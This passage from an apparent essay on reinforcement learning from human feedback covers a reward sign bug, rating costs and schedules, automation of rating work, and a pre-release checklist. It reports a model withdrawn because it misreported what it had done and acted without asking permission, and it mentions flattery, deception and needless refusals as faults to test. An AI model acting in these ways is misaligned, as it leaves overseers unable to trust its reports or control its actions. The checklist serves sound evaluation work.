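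A later case suggests that the stricter approach can affect decisions. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI dropped a model planned for October 2026 because it was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation doesn't show whether a reward model caused these faults.

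### A reward with the wrong sign

Even an accurate reward model can train a bad policy if the surrounding code has a bug. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole objective would have produced $-r+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language and usually leads to gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the policy in effect maximised

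$$-r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text that was still fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Testing the reward model on held-out pairs would not have caught this error, because it occurred after the model had produced its score. Developers can catch this kind of error by putting a few obviously good and bad continuations through the complete reward calculation before each run and confirming that the good ones earn more. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line. With such a safeguard, any rater who saw something badly wrong could have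 stopped the run while the researchers slept.

### People, ratings and computation

The number of raters can be small, but it is harder to limit the number of judgements. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected early in their project. Meta's 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons would cost about $1.1 million at 75 cents each, roughly the rate *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid. The real cost was probably higher, because raters also wrote prompts and the conversations averaged almost four turns.

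Collecting ratings also takes longer than training. One step of reinforcement learning on the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted between 18 and 37 hours. Collecting 14 weekly batches of ratings took more than three months. A team must have its training and testing programs ready before ratings arrive, and Lambert warns that data that doesn't fit them easily often goes stale. He advises buyers to aim for a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week of a contract.

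Keeping the cycle running also takes engineers. *CharacterFlywheel* lists more than 50 authors and engineers for a product with a new version about once a month. Much of their work was tracking refusals, preachy language, emojis and repeated phrases in every version. Some faults they found did not come from the reward model. For example, the policy went from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response in 120 training steps even though they removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, because it imitated earlier messages in the conversation.

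Software now does many of the repetitive tasks. Language models wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts that Bai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. At Meta, programs select varied conversations for rating, and language models check the responses for several faults. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without goblins. Language models can also extend a small set of human labels to a much larger dataset, as they did for Skywork-Reward-V2. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

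In DeepSeek-V4, the policy also serves as the reward model, which removes one source of delay because the reward model improves along with the policy. But the two may share new mistakes, and the human annotations that guide the reward model can still become outdated. People still need to decide which behaviours count as faults, try the system themselves and judge whether it is ready.

### An acceptance checklist

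These cases suggest the following checks before a new version reaches all users.

| Step | Check | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Have trusted raters repeat a sample of the newest judgements | Agreement has dropped sharply, or raters are rewarding a shortcut such as copying |
| Reward model | Test it on pairs from the current policy, with several labels per pair | Accuracy is close to chance on a type of request where raters agree |
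| Training program | Put obviously good and bad responses through the full reward calculation | A bad response earns more than a good one |
| Trained policy | Score it with a reward model trained on separate ratings, and have people compare it with the previous version | The training reward has risen, but the separate score or people's preference has fallen |
| Known faults | Give both versions the same tests for flattery, deception and needless refusals | A serious fault has increased by more than sampling error, even if users prefer the new version |
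| Hands-on testing | Let experienced testers use the system freely | A tester reports a possible serious fault that nobody has yet measured |
| Limited release | Offer it to a small share of users, with the previous version ready to restore | Serious faults appear in real conversations, or the team cannot restore the old version quickly |

Bai and colleagues tried the separate score in the fourth row. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one model to train a policy. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This divergence is a useful warning, but both models had learned from the same raters, so the row also requires a human comparison.

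Hands-on testing will produce false alarms, and a team can't delay a release every time someone dislikes the tone. A reasonable rule is to pause the release after a tester's report for long enough to write prompts that should reveal the suspected fault and run them on both versions. For GPT-4o, that might have taken a few days.
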